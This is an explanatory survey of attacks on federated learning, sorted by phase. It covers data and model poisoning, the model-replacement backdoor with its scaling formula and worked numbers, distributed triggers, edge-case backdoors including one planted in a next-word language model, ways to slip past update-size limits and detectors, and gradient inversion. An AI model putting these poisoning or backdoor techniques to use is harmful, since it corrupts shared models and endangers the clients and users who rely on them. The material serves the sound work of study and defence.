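# Threat models for federated learning, phase by phase: training, parameter exchange, aggregation and prediction

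## How a round of federated learning works and who could attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. Google researchers coined the name in 2016, and phone keyboards are still the best-known use. Apple has also trained parts of Siri this way, groups of hospitals have used federated learning on medical records, and banks have used it to detect fraud.

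The case for leaving the data in place goes back to McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. What people type and photograph on their phones is private, and there is a lot of it, so it is better not to copy it to a data centre. It is also better training material than the public substitutes, since people do not write text messages the way they write Wikipedia articles. Normal phone use also provides labels, because the next word a user types is the correct answer for a model predicting that word. Unlike the raw data, an update serves only to improve the current model, and the server can delete it after use.

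The same paper acknowledged that clients must still trust the server to some degree. A footnote explained that if a model has a separate parameter for each word, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words the user typed. Keeping the data on the user's device reduces how much of it others see, but the size of the reduction depends on the update.

### One round, step by step

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual cycle. In each round, the server selects some of the available clients; a phone is typically available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program. They run the program on their own data, usually for many small steps of gradient descent, each of which adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a batch of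 examples. Each client then uploads its update. The server aggregates the updates it receives, often without waiting for slow clients, and applies the result to the shared model.

The half-trained models that clients receive during this cycle make no live predictions for users. When training stops, engineers test the candidates, compare the best one with the previous version on some devices, and release it in stages. The prediction phase, in which the model answers real queries, begins only after that.

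The standard rule for aggregation is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which takes the mean of the updates and weights each by the amount of data behind it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on which that client trained, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. Suppose one parameter stands at 1.00, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples return updates of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. Their shares of the data are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the parameter moves by

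$$0.1(0.5) + 0.3(0.1) + 0.6(-0.2) = 0.05 + 0.03 - 0.12 = -0.04$$

and ends at 0.96. The largest client has pulled it down although the other two pushed it up. A real model repeats this sum for each of its parameters, often millions of them.

The formula doesn't limit the values a client can send. If the smallest client returned 50 instead of 0.5, the parameter would be 5.91. A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean with a calculation, such as the median, that limits the influence of a few bad updates, but the available software rarely includes one. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen platforms and simulators from industry and universities. All of them offer FedAvg, but only three offer a robust rule.

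Clients take many local steps per round because sending parameters over a phone connection takes far longer than computing them. In a test by McMahan and colleagues, with handwritten digits shuffled evenly among clients, reaching 99% accuracy took 626 rounds when each client sent a single gradient (the direction of one step) and 20 rounds when each made five passes over its data in batches of ten. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the same change cut the count only from 483 rounds to 229.

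### Phones and institutions

Federations of phones and federations of hospitals differ so much that an attack that works in one may fail in the other. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other consumer devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that there are between a million and ten billion of them. The server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. At least 5% of the clients in a round can be expected to drop out before it ends.

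In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) reports that there are usually no more than about a hundred of them. They are almost always online, the server knows each one's identity, and most take part in every round. A corrupt hospital among ten equally weighted clients supplies a tenth of every average, whereas a corrupt phone among millions has very little influence. The hospital can also observe how the model changes and adjust its attack as training goes on.

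*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a real cross-device system. Google trained a Japanese language model for Gboard, its Android keyboard, with 6,500 phones per round for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and 8.5 million contributed. The rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so each contributing phone trained a little more than twice on average, and an attacker with a single phone would have had about as many chances to attack.

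Those figures describe Google's older system. In the new one, which already trains Gboard models, phones encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments instead of computing updates themselves. These are server processors designed to keep a program's memory secret even from the machine's owner and to prove which program is running. The rounds then take place inside that hardware. This design goes against the advice of Avent and colleagues, who in 2019 strongly recommended not sending raw examples to such hardware because a break-in would expose the examples themselves and not just updates. But it lets outsiders inspect the training program, which they could not do before. The classic round remains the model for most attack research and for federations without such hardware.

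In either setting the clients' data differ in distribution, because each dataset reflects one person, place or institution. Such data are called non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed. For example, people slant their handwriting differently, and photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia. Parked cars are covered with snow in winter in some regions but not in others, and different people follow the same opening words with different next words. Some clients also hold far more data than others. Client availability adds another bias, because phones tend to charge at night and the server therefore receives updates from different longitudes at different hours. Since honest clients' updates differ from one another, an unusual update is only weak evidence that a client is dishonest.

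### What each phase exposes, and to whom

An attacker can get at this process in four phases: local training, the exchange of parameters, aggregation and prediction. (Published surveys draw the lines in several ways.)

During local training, only the client can inspect its data, so the server cannot check whether the client trained on genuine records, doctored ones or none. During the exchange, the model and the clients' updates travel over a network. At aggregation, the updates are collected in one place, and whoever controls it also controls the next model that every client receives. At prediction, anyone who can query the finished model could attack it, and in a cross-device deployment, hundreds of millions of phones may hold a copy.

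Four kinds of attacker correspond roughly to these phases:

- A **client**, or someone who has taken over its device, sees the shared model in each round it joins and can send back whatever it likes.
- The **server**, or an intruder on it, sees messages from all clients in all rounds. Without further protection that includes every individual update.
- An **eavesdropper** reads the traffic between client and server without taking part in the training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, also consider a middleman who alters the messages on the way, which is a stronger attacker.
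- A **user of the deployed model** can put questions to it and study the answers. With full control of a phone that stores the model, the user can read the parameters too. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, class such users as outsiders, though nothing stops a former client from becoming one.

Clients and servers can each be honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but studies everything it receives, while a malicious party also breaks the protocol. For servers, the distinction reflects a practical difference in access. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) ties the honest-but-curious server to an attacker who can store and analyse all incoming data but cannot deploy new code, which is roughly the position of an employee with read access. A malicious server can also,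 for instance, invent clients and feed their messages into a round to isolate one real person's contribution. Many privacy guarantees hold only against honest-but-curious attackers.

Most of the literature deals with three attacker goals, two of which involve changing how the model behaves. The first is to spoil the model, so that it becomes inaccurate across the board or never finishes learning. Papers often call this an untargeted or Byzantine attack. The second is to plant a backdoor, which makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chooses. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but gets other cars right. Ordinary accuracy tests before release would probably catch a spoiled model but could easily miss a backdoor. Attackers achieve both goals by poisoning, which means corrupting either the training data or the update itself. Corrupting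 the update gives them more freedom because they don't need to find data that would produce it.

The remaining goal is to learn private data. In an inference attack, the attacker deduces facts about the training data from updates, aggregates or the finished model. The attacker may learn only whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference), or may reconstruct training examples from an update (gradient inversion). A curious server can attempt this without disturbing the training, so the attack can't be detected from the model's accuracy.

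A user of the deployed model can also attack it without access to training. In an evasion attack, the user alters an input, often slightly, so that the model makes a wrong prediction, without changing the model itself. Centrally trained models face this threat too, but a client in a federation has an advantage because it has already seen the parameters of versions of the model.

### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

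Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. This is enough for FedAvg, because each client can multiply its update by its number of examples, and the server can divide the sum of those products by the total number of examples to get the mean. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. For example, two clients have the values 7 and 12 and agree on the mask 58, with all arithmetic wrapping round at 100 so that results stay between 0 and 99. The first sends 7 + 58 = 65. The second sends 12 − 58 = −46, which wraps round to 54. Either number alone looks random to the server, but 65 + 54 = 119, which wraps round to 19, the true sum. If a client drops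 out, its partners' masks no longer cancel, so clients distribute encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand, which lets the remaining clients help the server remove those masks. A second mask protects a client whose message is only late. The design tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. Against an honest-but-curious server, it is secure if removing a mask requires the cooperation of more than half of the clients; against a server that falsely reports who has dropped out, the threshold rises to two thirds. The protocol does not reduce what the sum itself reveals, and it also hides poisoned updates from the server.

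Differential privacy limits what the output of training can reveal about any one person. In its client-level form it compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by all the records of a single client. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

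With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, an observer of the model can hardly tell whether the client took part. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, adapted FedAvg to meet this definition by clipping updates and adding noise. Clipping shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.2 in the earlier example, the update of 0.5 becomes 0.2, the other two stay as they are, and the parameter goes to 0.93 instead of 0.96. Random Gaussian noise, scaled to the most that one clipped client could contribute, then hides that client's contribution. On data from 763,430 users, their method matched the 17.5% next-word accuracy of ordinary training with $\varepsilon = 4.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, using about sixty times the computation. Since $e^{4.6}$ is about 100, one person's data could still make some outcome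 a hundred times more likely in the worst case. Daly, Eichner and colleagues report values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard models. At the top of that range the factor is close to 900,000, which is a very weak guarantee by itself. These guarantees also depend on the server adding the noise honestly. Clients can instead add a little noise each and let secure aggregation sum it, but when Google tried this for a text-selection model, the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

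## Ways of sorting the attacks by phase

*A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (Moore, Imteaj and colleagues, 2023) divides federated learning into the same four phases: training, parameter exchange, aggregation and prediction. The survey is mainly about blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and covers the phases in only four paragraphs. Its scheme is still a good place to start because it follows the order in which a round runs and separates parameter exchange from aggregation, whereas most other surveys treat both as part of training.

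They place poisoning in the training phase. Nobody validates a client's local data, and early on the server has no record of a client's past behaviour to judge it by. The attacker may want wrong predictions or may just want training to take longer. During the exchange, an outsider can intercept the model on its way down or the updates on their way up, copy the parameters, and try to reconstruct the data or estimate its distribution. At aggregation, misleading updates enter the shared model and so reach every client. An attacker who understands the system well may also go for the server directly, and the server may itself try to infer private data. In the prediction phase they list evasion and inference attacks on the deployed model. (They add that undetected attacks grow stronger as the phases repeat, which is a claim about rounds and needs its own evidence.)

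Some of the survey's statements are wrong if read literally. It says that "training data is sent to participants for learning", but clients already hold the data, as its own introduction to federated learning explains. It also says that evasion attacks "contaminate training data during aggregation", but the server has only updates at that stage, and evasion attacks do not affect training. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, point out that people sometimes mistake evasion for data poisoning because both involve altering data. The difference matters when choosing a defence, because screening clients' updates does not stop an outsider from altering a photograph to fool the model after its release.

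Moore and colleagues also write that the central server "may learn to become malicious" under the influence of poisoning. A server that averages poisoned updates distributes a bad model but still runs the same program. A server becomes malicious when its operator decides to cheat or an intruder takes it over, and filtering updates prevents neither. Moore and colleagues also describe honest-but-curious servers as carrying out model poisoning, which by definition only a malicious server would do.

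These slips are easy to correct, but the scheme also has a more serious gap. The survey lists free-riding, in which a client sends a fake update to get the shared model without doing the work, as an attack but doesn't place it in any of the four phases. The survey also rates the impact of different types of attack as low, medium or high, with inference and poisoning at high and evasion and free-riding at medium. It doesn't rate the phases themselves, so readers can't tell from the ratings which phase is weakest.

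### Other ways to draw the lines

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses*, describe an older scheme with three phases: data and behaviour auditing, training, and prediction. Auditing means checking the quality of clients' data and their past conduct. Treating it as a separate phase draws attention to labels that were wrong, or devices that an attacker already controlled, before training began. However, most federations can perform these checks only indirectly. Chen, Gui and colleagues drop the auditing phase on the grounds that most attacks fall in the other two.

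Li and colleagues also begin before training, with the selection of clients. Clients bid for a place by promising computing power, bandwidth and data, and a dishonest client may exaggerate to get in. They also add a stage after training, when the service provider hands out rewards and clients may overstate what they spent in order to collect more. Neither kind of fraud fits a scheme that runs from local training to prediction. The importance of these frauds depends on the federation, since companies that share the profits of a joint model have plenty of reason to exaggerate, while phone users who never bid for a place or expect payment have little. Selection still matters in both cases, because an attacker with many fake clients has to get them admitted at that stage.

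Chen, Gui and colleagues classify each attack by the phase in which it happens and by whether a client, the server or an outsider carries it out. They also mark whether it violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. Their classification shows that the server can poison the model as well as clients can, since the model passes back and forth between them. Their most useful observation is that attacks belonging to the prediction phase can begin before training ends. Once the model is good enough, a client can treat its current copy as finished and start these attacks, which can be many rounds before users first get access at release.

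Other surveys concentrate on training. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) separates training from prediction, and insiders (clients and the server) from outsiders (eavesdroppers and users of the finished model). It then concentrates on insiders, who can do more, and explicitly omits attacks at prediction. That is reasonable for a short survey, but readers who treat its summary table as complete will miss evasion and model extraction, in which a user copies a model by querying it. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a longer survey by much the same team, has the same emphasis but also gives a good argument against it, which is that evasion needs extra attention in federated learning because clients have already seen the model's parameters, whereas attackers of an ordinary online service often see only its answers.

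*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) describes the server as having access to the clients' updates, who sent them, which labels each client holds and possibly how much data each client has. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server, so "the server" can refer to attackers with quite different powers.

The same survey shows that the four phases assume horizontal federated learning, which the phone keyboards use and in which clients hold the same kinds of facts about different people. In vertical federated learning, clients hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one town might. The finished vertical model is split among the parties, which must combine partial results to make each prediction. Exchange and prediction therefore overlap, and an eavesdropper can still read traffic between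 the parties after training ends.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on vulnerability of federated learning*, do without phases and sort by what the attacker tampers with or intercepts and what suffers. Flipping labels in a client's data is an attack from data to model. Sending a corrupted update, or a free-rider's empty one, goes from model to model, and recovering records from an update goes from model to data. They class backdoors as composite, because the attacker tampers with both data and updates. This sorting shows what an attacker needs access to, but some cases fit it badly. Under FedAvg a client can lie about how many examples it has. Take the three clients from the earlier example, with 100, 300 and 600 examples and updates of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. If the smallest claims 9,100 examples, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91 and the parameter goes to

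$$1.00 + 0.91(0.5) + 0.03(0.1) + 0.06(-0.2) = 1.446$$

instead of 0.96. Xie and colleagues file this under data to model, although the attacker has changed neither its data nor its update. In terms of phases it is easy to describe: the lie travels with the update and does its work at aggregation. Evasion has no place in their scheme, which covers only attacks on the learning process.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of the whole field from NIST, the United States standards agency. It sorts attacks first by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, make it misbehave or violate privacy. It also sorts them by stage, either training or deployment. Model poisoning appears under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks, which is reasonable because one technique can serve several goals. The taxonomy has two drawbacks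 for federated learning. It treats exchange and aggregation as part of training, and it discusses privacy attacks only at deployment. It therefore omits probably the best-known privacy attack on federated learning, in which a server reconstructs a photograph from a client's update.

Attacks can also be sorted by point of access instead of phase: the client's device, the server, the models produced by training, and the deployed model. A designer deciding what to secure may find this list the most practical. It also covers people whom the phase schemes tend to overlook, such as the engineers and analysts who compare models from several training runs before any are made public. A system that protects clients well against these analysts could still protect them poorly against whoever runs the server.

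### Entry phase and effect phase

Most schemes that sort attacks by phase place backdoors under training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey from 2025, does so in a column headed "phase affected", although a backdoor affects nobody until someone uses the model. According to the text beside the table, however, an insider can extend an attack from training into prediction. Nguyen and colleagues also give training as the time of a backdoor attack, but they describe a hidden trigger that works at prediction. In Moore and colleagues' description, a backdoor spans three of their four phases. The attacker plants it in training, it enters the shared model at aggregation, and it causes wrong predictions when the trigger appears.

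A phase label is ambiguous because it can refer to the phase in which the attacker acts (the entry phase) or the phase in which the harm appears (the effect phase). For an honest-but-curious attacker, acting means collecting the material for the attack.

A backdoor can enter during local training but do its harm only at prediction, and it can fail at several points in between. Suppose one client in a federation of 100 equally weighted clients wants the shared model to label green cars as birds. It can train on mislabelled green cars or build an update that has the same effect. Encrypting the traffic doesn't help, because the attacker is a legitimate sender. The backdoor then has to survive aggregation. If it needs some parameter to move by 0.5, and the honest clients leave that parameter alone, averaging cuts the movement to 0.005. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that this dilution can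 make backdoors planted through mislabelled data ineffective in federated learning. The attacker can send a much larger update to compensate, but a robust aggregation rule may block it. Honest clients' updates in later rounds may also weaken the backdoor, and engineers may discover it if they happen to test green cars before release.

Some backdoors require the attacker to act again at prediction. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, because the attacker adds a pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign, to the training examples and must later add it to the input as well. But a backdoor triggered by green cars doesn't need this second step, because green cars appear without the attacker's help. Lyu, Yu and Yang likewise describe targeted poisoning as working on unmodified inputs. A defender who filters incoming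 images might detect an odd sticker, but an image of a green car contains no added pattern to detect.

The time between an attack's entry and its effect is also the time available to stop it. Raj P V and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on training data, local updates, the shared model, or the server and its coordination of the clients. A backdoor has to get past every one of these defences that the federation uses. With gradient inversion, the defender has no such interval, because cancelling the model's release cannot restore a patient's privacy once a server has reconstructed their scan from an update.

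Some attacks don't fit into a single phase. Membership inference can happen during the training rounds or after the model is released, so it needs two entries. Untargeted poisoning can also show up in either phase. Vassilev and colleagues say that users typically feel the effects of availability attacks at deployment, but a server that measures accuracy during training may detect the damage within a few rounds, and a model that never learns anything useful may never be deployed.

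### The attacks by entry and effect

The surveys also disagree about who can mount some of these attacks. Both surveys by Lyu and her co-authors list the recovery of training inputs (gradient inversion) as something the server can do and a client can't, while Raj P V and colleagues list it as possible for both. The disagreement largely comes down to how many clients there are. As Lyu, Yu and Yang themselves explain, a client can compare two successive shared models and subtract its own contribution to get the combined contribution of all the other clients. In a federation of two hospitals, that is the other hospital's update, but in a Gboard round with 6,500 phones it is the sum of 6,499 updates, from which it is much harder to reconstruct anyone's text. A table of attacks therefore needs separate rows for gradient inversion by the server and by a client.

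A malicious server also needs its own row, which schemes that treat the server as honest-but-curious leave out. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a paper on verifiable aggregation, treats "aggregation attacks" as a class alongside poisoning and inference. In these attacks, the server may give some clients too much weight, drop honest clients' updates, or alter updates before combining them.

| Attack | Who mounts it | Entry phase | What it must get past | Effect phase |
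|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | Client | Local training | Averaging with honest updates; a robust aggregation rule; accuracy tests | Aggregation, as the shared model gets worse; prediction, if the model goes out anyway |
| Backdoor | Client | Local training | Averaging; a robust aggregation rule; honest updates in later rounds; tests that happen to include the chosen inputs | Prediction |
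| Free-riding | Client | Local training, which the client skips | Checks on what each client contributed | Aggregation, where the fake update adds nothing; prediction, when the client uses a model it did not help to train |
| Eavesdropping | Outsider on the network | Exchange | Encryption of the traffic | Exchange |
| Tampering in transit | Outsider who can alter messages | Exchange | Encryption and authentication of messages; then the same obstacles as poisoning | Aggregation or prediction, as with poisoning |
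| Gradient inversion by the server | Server | Exchange, when the update arrives | Secure aggregation; many local training steps; noise | Exchange |
| Gradient inversion by a client | Client | Exchange, when the next shared model arrives | Other clients' updates in the same sum; noise | Exchange |
| Model manipulation by a malicious server | Server's operator or an intruder | Aggregation | Proof of correct aggregation, where clients demand it | Prediction, for a sabotaged model; the next exchange, for a model designed to draw out data |
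| Membership inference | Client or server during training; user after release | Exchange or prediction | Differential privacy; a model that responds alike to records it has and has not seen | Same phase as entry |
| Evasion | User, who may be a former client | Prediction | Training on altered inputs; checks on inputs | Prediction |
| Model extraction | User who can only send queries | Prediction | Limits on queries and on the detail of answers | Prediction |

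The two network attacks depend heavily on how well the connection is protected. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, a paper from 2026, notes that interception works especially well on unencrypted links. With sound encryption and authentication, an outsider can still see that messages pass but can't read or usefully change them, leaving the exchange exposed mainly to the people at either end. Model extraction depends on what access the attacker already has. Moore and colleagues list it under exchange as well as among inference attacks in general, but a client has no need to extract a model that the server sends it in every round. The attack makes sense for someone who can only query the finished model, or for an eavesdropper who copies the parameters in transit.

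Most of the table's attacks on data enter and take effect in the same phase, so prevention has to work at that point. Poisoning by clients usually leaves time to catch it before it takes effect. The exceptions among attacks on data are those that alter the model to learn something. In one that Lyu, Yu and colleagues describe, a client sends an update designed to make the model worse on a particular record, then checks the next shared model. If the error on that record has fallen sharply, another client has probably trained on it. This membership inference attack enters during local training, as poisoning does, and takes effect one exchange later. A server that monitors only for lasting damage to accuracy could easily miss it, because the honest client's training repairs the damage.

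## The case that local training is the weakest phase

In federated learning, only a client can see its own data and training. Engineers who suspect bad data in centralised machine learning can inspect the records and remove strange ones, but Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues point out that federated learning rules this out. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* that federated learning therefore runs a greater risk of poisoning than centralised learning.

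A client also decides how it trains. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who has taken over a phone with malware. The attacker chooses the phone's training data and settings, such as the number of passes over the data, can rewrite the resulting parameters before the phone sends them, and can change methods between rounds. The frameworks of the time didn't verify that a client had trained correctly, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no way to keep every compromised device out of a federation of thousands.

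A bad update from one hospital affects every hospital in the federation, whereas a bad model that a hospital trains alone harms only its own patients. An attacker may also need only a phone to become a client, but would have to break into a machine that a company guards to take over the server.

These works show that malicious clients can do harm, and some compare different kinds of poisoning, but none ranks local training against the other three phases. Calling it the weakest phase also assumes that attackers can get enough clients into the training rounds and that the server can't filter out their updates.

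### Poisoning the data

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples and then runs the normal training program on them. The simplest version is label flipping, in which a client might relabel all its pictures of dogs as cats. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, stress that the attacker doesn't need to understand the model or tamper with the software, so a non-expert could do it, or be bribed to.

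One simulation used 50 clients, five of which trained in each of 200 rounds, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, the shared model recognised about 69% of the dogs. When 10% of the clients labelled their dog pictures as cats, that figure fell by 8 percentage points. With 30% it fell to about 20%, and with 40% the model recognised no dogs. Even then, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs make up a tenth of the test pictures. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy might attribute such a drop to chance.

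The same results show the limits of label flipping. One malicious client among the 50 had no measurable effect on the classification of dogs. The clients all held evenly shuffled data, which few real federations have. Tolpegin and colleagues could also separate malicious from honest updates by comparing the parameters that feed the output for the attacked class, but a server can do this only if it can read individual updates.

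In Tolpegin and colleagues' tests, how often the model already confused two classes was a poor guide to how much damage flipping labels between them did. The unpoisoned model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds. Yet with 10% of clients malicious, flipping dogs to cats lowered accuracy on dogs by 8 points, while flipping aeroplanes to birds lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 10. A recent attack described by Raj P V and colleagues is nonetheless based on the idea that easily confused classes make good targets. It averages the model's internal features for each class and flips labels towards the nearest class.

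Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct and alters the pictures instead. Suppose the attacker wants the model to take one particular photograph of an aeroplane, $t$, for a bird. It starts with an ordinary photograph of a bird, $b$, and looks for an altered version $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

where $f$ gives the network's internal representation of a picture and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the altered bird close to the aeroplane inside the network, and the second keeps it looking like a bird to a person. Anyone checking the label would correctly approve it. Training then teaches the model that pictures with this internal representation are birds, and the aeroplane has nearly the same representation. (Raj P V and colleagues print the formula with the bird in both terms, which can't be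 right, since the unaltered bird would then be the best solution.)

A malicious client rarely needs clean-label poisoning. As *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes, the victim in federated learning can't see the attacker's data, so the attacker can use wrong labels. Clean labels matter where someone certifies them, as a group of hospitals might. They could also matter when the client is honest. Liang and colleagues count it as data poisoning when a client uses poisoned data "passively", and an outsider who plants doctored pictures where a client will collect them doesn't need to control the client. However, Raj P V and colleagues consider clean-label attacks unfeasible when clients' data differ in distribution, as they usually do.

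Raj P V and colleagues also describe attackers who generate their own training examples. A malicious client uses the shared model to train a generator, a second network that produces imitations of the other clients' data. It then trains on the imitations in a way that harms the shared model. This lets the client attack a class even if it owns few examples of it.

### Poisoning the update

In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, and so can send updates that no dataset would produce. Liang and colleagues report that recent studies find model poisoning more dangerous than data poisoning.

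Above all, the attacker can enlarge its update to make up for the dilution that averaging causes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned this into an attack called model replacement. Let $m$ equally weighted clients take part in a round, let $w_t$ be the current model, and let $\Delta_a$ be the attacker's update. FedAvg then gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{k \neq a}\Delta_k\Big)$$

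The attacker has already trained a model $x$ that contains its backdoor and wants $w_{t+1}$ to equal $x$. Solving for its own update gives

$$\Delta_a = m\,(x - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a}\Delta_k \;\approx\; m\,(x - w_t)$$

The attacker doesn't know the other clients' updates, so it leaves their sum out and sends $m(x - w_t)$. The model then differs from the target $x$ by that sum divided by $m$.

Take ten clients and a single parameter that stands at 2.0. The attacker wants 3.0, a change of 1, so it sends 10. If the other nine changes sum to 0.2, the new value is

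$$2.0 + \frac{10 + 0.2}{10} = 3.02$$

If the attacker had sent its change of 1 without multiplying it, the parameter would have moved only to 2.12. A real attacker applies the same factor to every parameter.

The approximation holds best near convergence, when the model has learned most of what the clients' data have in common. Honest updates then mostly reflect differences between the clients' data, so some raise a parameter, others lower it, and the sum is small. Early in training, honest updates move the parameter in the same direction. If the nine honest changes summed to 8, the parameter would end up at 3.8, well past the target. Large honest updates in the following rounds would also tend to overwrite the backdoor.

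When clients have different amounts of data, the factor is the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's own number, according to *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020). A client with 100 of 1,000 examples has to multiply by 10, while one with 600 needs only 1.67. An attacker who doesn't know the total can raise the factor a little each round and check whether the backdoor has started to work, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest. The factor doesn't have to be exact. With a factor of 5, the parameter in the example would go to 2.52, and in their tests a backdoor often worked after such partial replacement.

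Model replacement's main weakness is its large update. A change of 10 stands out in a round where the other nine sum to 0.2, even if some of those nine are much larger than their sum suggests because they partly cancel out. With secure aggregation, the server would see only the total of 10.2. That might still look odd so late in training, but the server couldn't tell which client to exclude. Without secure aggregation, the attacker has to make the update smaller. If it controls two clients in the round, each can send 5. It can also penalize any feature that the server's detector checks during its own training, or choose a backdoor that requires less change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of size 53.3 to make a word predictor finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" halved that to 26.7. How well a server can filter such updates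 is disputed separately.

Model poisoning can also degrade the model. Training improves a model only while the combined update points roughly in the direction that reduces the error. Liang and colleagues describe an attack that chooses malicious updates to point the combined update the opposite way, so the model gets worse with each round.

### Experiments with backdoors

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried model replacement on two tasks. For the image task, they divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a particular feature, such as green paint, as birds, and held all the training pictures with that feature. It mixed 20 of them into each batch of 64 so that the model would still learn to classify other pictures. After one malicious client took part in one round, the shared model classified these cars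 as birds almost 100% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on other pictures. The effect then slowly faded. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed to plant the backdoor.

These results show that the mechanism works, but the near-100% figure comes from rotated and cropped copies of just three green-car images that the attacker had not trained on. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 images of green cars, and the result doesn't show that the model would misclassify green cars in general.

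The other task was next-word prediction, with about 80,000 Reddit users as the clients and 100 of them in each round. An attacker with eight clients averaged 50% accuracy on the backdoor over 100 rounds, which is high for a task where ordinary accuracy peaks at about 20%. According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning would have needed 400 clients to do as well, but the figure in the results section is 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000. By either figure, an attacker using data poisoning would have needed at least fifty times as many clients as one who controlled the update.

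Attackers who control several clients can also divide a backdoor's trigger among them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack) with four clients, each of which trained on handwritten digits marked with only its own part of a pixel pattern. The poisoned model still classified a 4 correctly when any single part was added, but classified it as a 2 when all four were. Fifty rounds after the attack, the whole pattern still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% when one attacker had planted all of it. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels about equal in the two attacks, but the comparison still favours the divided attack because its members sent four enlarged updates in four different rounds and the lone attacker sent one.

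In their tests of repeated poisoning, they also put every attacker into every round, which an attacker in a large federation couldn't count on. Enlarging the updates also reduced the shared model's ordinary accuracy, an effect that didn't appear in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' results. On a harder image task with 200 classes, multiplying the updates by 110 cut that accuracy to 2.75% in the round of the attack. The model recovered in later rounds, but a server that tested each new model would have detected the drop.

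Wang and colleagues' *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* responds to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). By their account, the earlier paper had found that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise largely stopped model replacement. Wang and colleagues instead targeted rare inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker labels as trucks, or sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled as ones. Almost no honest client has such examples, so honest updates rarely correct the error.

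Even plain data poisoning, which had failed in the earlier studies, worked with targets like these. The backdoor was weak when the attacker trained on too few rare examples or on nothing else. When honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. In a stronger version, the attacker also edits the update by pulling its model back to within a fixed distance of the shared model at intervals during training, so that the update stays within a size limit.

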